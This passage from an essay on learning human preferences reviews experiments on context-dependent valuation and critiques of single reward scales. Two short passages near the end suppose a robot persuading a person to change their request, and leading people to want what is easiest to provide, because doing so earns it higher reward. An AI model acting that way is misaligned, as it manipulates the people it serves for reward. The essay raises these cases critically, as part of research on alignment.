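Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri tested 800 people in 2021, 100 in each of eight versions of a task. Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe the design and reanalyse the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. People first learned about four pairs of abstract symbols by choosing between the symbols and seeing what they won. In each pair, one symbol paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Payouts were 10 points in two pairs and 1 point in the other two. After 120 choices, the researchers put the symbols into new pairs.

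One new pair combined the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time. They seem to have learned which symbol was good for its pair and then used that judgement in a pair where it didn't apply. Comparing a reward model's scores across prompts makes the same mistake.

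*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with 561 people in 11 countries, including India, Iran, Japan, Morocco and the United States. People chose the more valuable symbol 33 per cent of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country. When the same people then made the same choice with the odds and payouts written out, they chose the better option 60 per cent of the time. Risk aversion therefore doesn't explain the result, because the written version carried the same risk.

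This is in effect an information test, and the learned preference failed it. A program given only the choices between symbols would have inferred that most people prefer 0.75 points to 2.5. It would have predicted their behaviour in that task correctly but been wrong about how most of them rank the payoffs.

Psychologists have two main explanations. In range adaptation, people rescale each payoff by the best and worst payoffs in its context, so 10 points in one pair and 1 point in another both count as full marks. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that reaching a goal is rewarding in itself. In their model, the reward a person feels is

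ω × (1 if they got the best available result, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points,

with points rescaled so that the largest payoff is 1. The weight ω averaged 0.56 in the data from the 800 people. As a simplified check, treat any payout as a success. The symbol worth 2.5 points then has a felt value of 0.25, and the one worth 0.75 points has 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.075 = 0.45. The worse symbol wins for any ω above about 0.26.

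Both explanations fit that task fairly well, so Molinaro and Collins designed another task to separate them. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. In one set, the middle symbol often appeared with the low one alone, so choosing it was often a success. In the other set, it often appeared with the high one alone, so choosing it was a failure. Both sets had the same range of payoffs, so range adaptation predicts no preference between the two middle symbols.

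When the two symbols were offered together, people chose the one that had often succeeded 76 per cent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points and the other at 39, although both had yielded about 50 and they had seen every payoff. The result held in a second group of 55 people, and in a control group of 50 who could also see the payoffs of unavailable symbols. This is good evidence that people valued success in addition to the points. It doesn't rule out range adaptation everywhere, and the range adaptation model fitted slightly more people in one of the three older data sets.

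If achieving a goal is an end in itself, a reward can change with the goal and still contain no value. The bare rule for the hall is such a reward, giving 1 for whichever room the person was looking for. But the ratings of 56 and 39 show that people still associate the feeling of success with the object after the goal is gone. A learner should attribute that part of the reward to achieving the goal and keep it separate from the points, which are worth the same under any goal.

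The preference a researcher records may depend partly on what the comparison question makes people think about. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which people rated either how they felt about the options or how many points they expected. The context had less effect on the later choices of those who had estimated points.

### Doubts about a single scale

Some critics think the search for one underlying preference is mistaken. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or comfort, then weighs those standards against each other for the situation, and then decides. A learned reward captures the result of the weighing but not the standards behind it. If the situation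 changes, the weights may change too, and the reward doesn't show how.

People may sometimes be unable to rank two options or call them equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the completeness axiom requires a verdict on every pair, even a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice. Improving one option slightly can distinguish a tie from a missing verdict. If an apple and a banana are equally good, adding a penny to the apple makes it the better option. But someone torn between a free country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may stay torn after a small pay rise is added to one option. If their choices split evenly both before and after the rise, a Bradley–Terry model would assign the rise no value, even though they prefer higher pay in every other comparison.

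Preferences are also layered by time horizon. Alice may want ice cream tonight and good health over the next ten years, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the problem of which layer should have authority when they conflict. De Font-Reaulx objects to a single utility scale for a related reason. It can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it helps her avoid flu. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward for single steps can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes what the person promised.

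Making the reward depend on context seems to answer much of this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to get itself into contexts with higher rewards. In the hall example, suppose the robot is in the passage and the person asks for the kitchen. Going round through the hall earns 0.81. If the robot could spend one step persuading the person to ask for the study instead, it would earn 0.9. Each score is correct for its own goal, but the robot would still do the wrong thing because it used the scores to compare goals, and nothing in the data supported that comparison.

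They propose fixing this by leaving such comparisons undefined. The system would rank two histories only if the same instructions took effect at the same times in both, and would have no preference between one schedule of instructions and another. They say it is still unclear how to build such a system at scale.

Defenders of learned preferences can fairly answer part of the criticism by pointing out that a constructed preference needn't be arbitrary, and that a program could try to learn the three stages. De Font-Reaulx thinks the links between values make this learning easier, because a few basic values explain many others. The program would still need an assumption about how people reason, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, so that a rushed choice counts for less than a considered one. This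 is more plausible than assuming people choose almost perfectly, though their behaviour alone can't confirm it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily weigh cost against quality. A robot fetching things from two rooms is clearly doing a narrow task. Their objection applies to an assistant that acts for someone across their whole life. For such an assistant, they would aim for agreed standards of good assistance instead of a reward learned from the person's choices.

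### When a means becomes an end

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people's ends and means often change, a possibility not considered so far. One of his examples is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea when he no longer needs the money. Allport called this functional autonomy, meaning that the motive has become independent of the purpose it once served.

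Suppose someone has gone to the door on the way to the kitchen for years, and keeps going there after builders brick up the kitchen. They may not know the kitchen is closed, they may be acting from habit, or they may have come to like the spot. The developer can tell them, give the habit time to fade, and then ask them to choose between visiting the door and visiting the passage, with both visits ending back in the hall. If they still pick the door 73 per cent of the time, it is now worth about 1 more to them than the passage. It would be wrong to dismiss this preference as conflation, because it persists without the kitchen.

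The learner should then record a reward for the door and when that reward began. The earlier trips are still evidence about the kitchen. A program that fits one reward to both periods might give the door a reward of 0.5, which is wrong for both. Marklund and colleagues' definition of conflation compares a learned reward with a fixed true one, so it applies separately before and after the change.

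How the want arose also matters, especially if the robot helped produce it. A robot rewarded for satisfying people could earn high reward by leading them to like whatever is easiest to provide. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. The information test also fails to detect this, because a want the robot produced can persist through every change in the facts.

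It also helps to ask whether the person would like to keep the want. The retired sailor may be glad of his love of the sea. Someone who began washing their hands to avoid infection and now can't stop may wish to be rid of the urge, even though it no longer depends on any belief about germs. Both wants have outlived their purpose, and a reward fitted to choices would treat them alike. The record should therefore include whether the person wants to keep the want, as well as how strong it is. An assistant should ask again from time to time, because the answer can also change.
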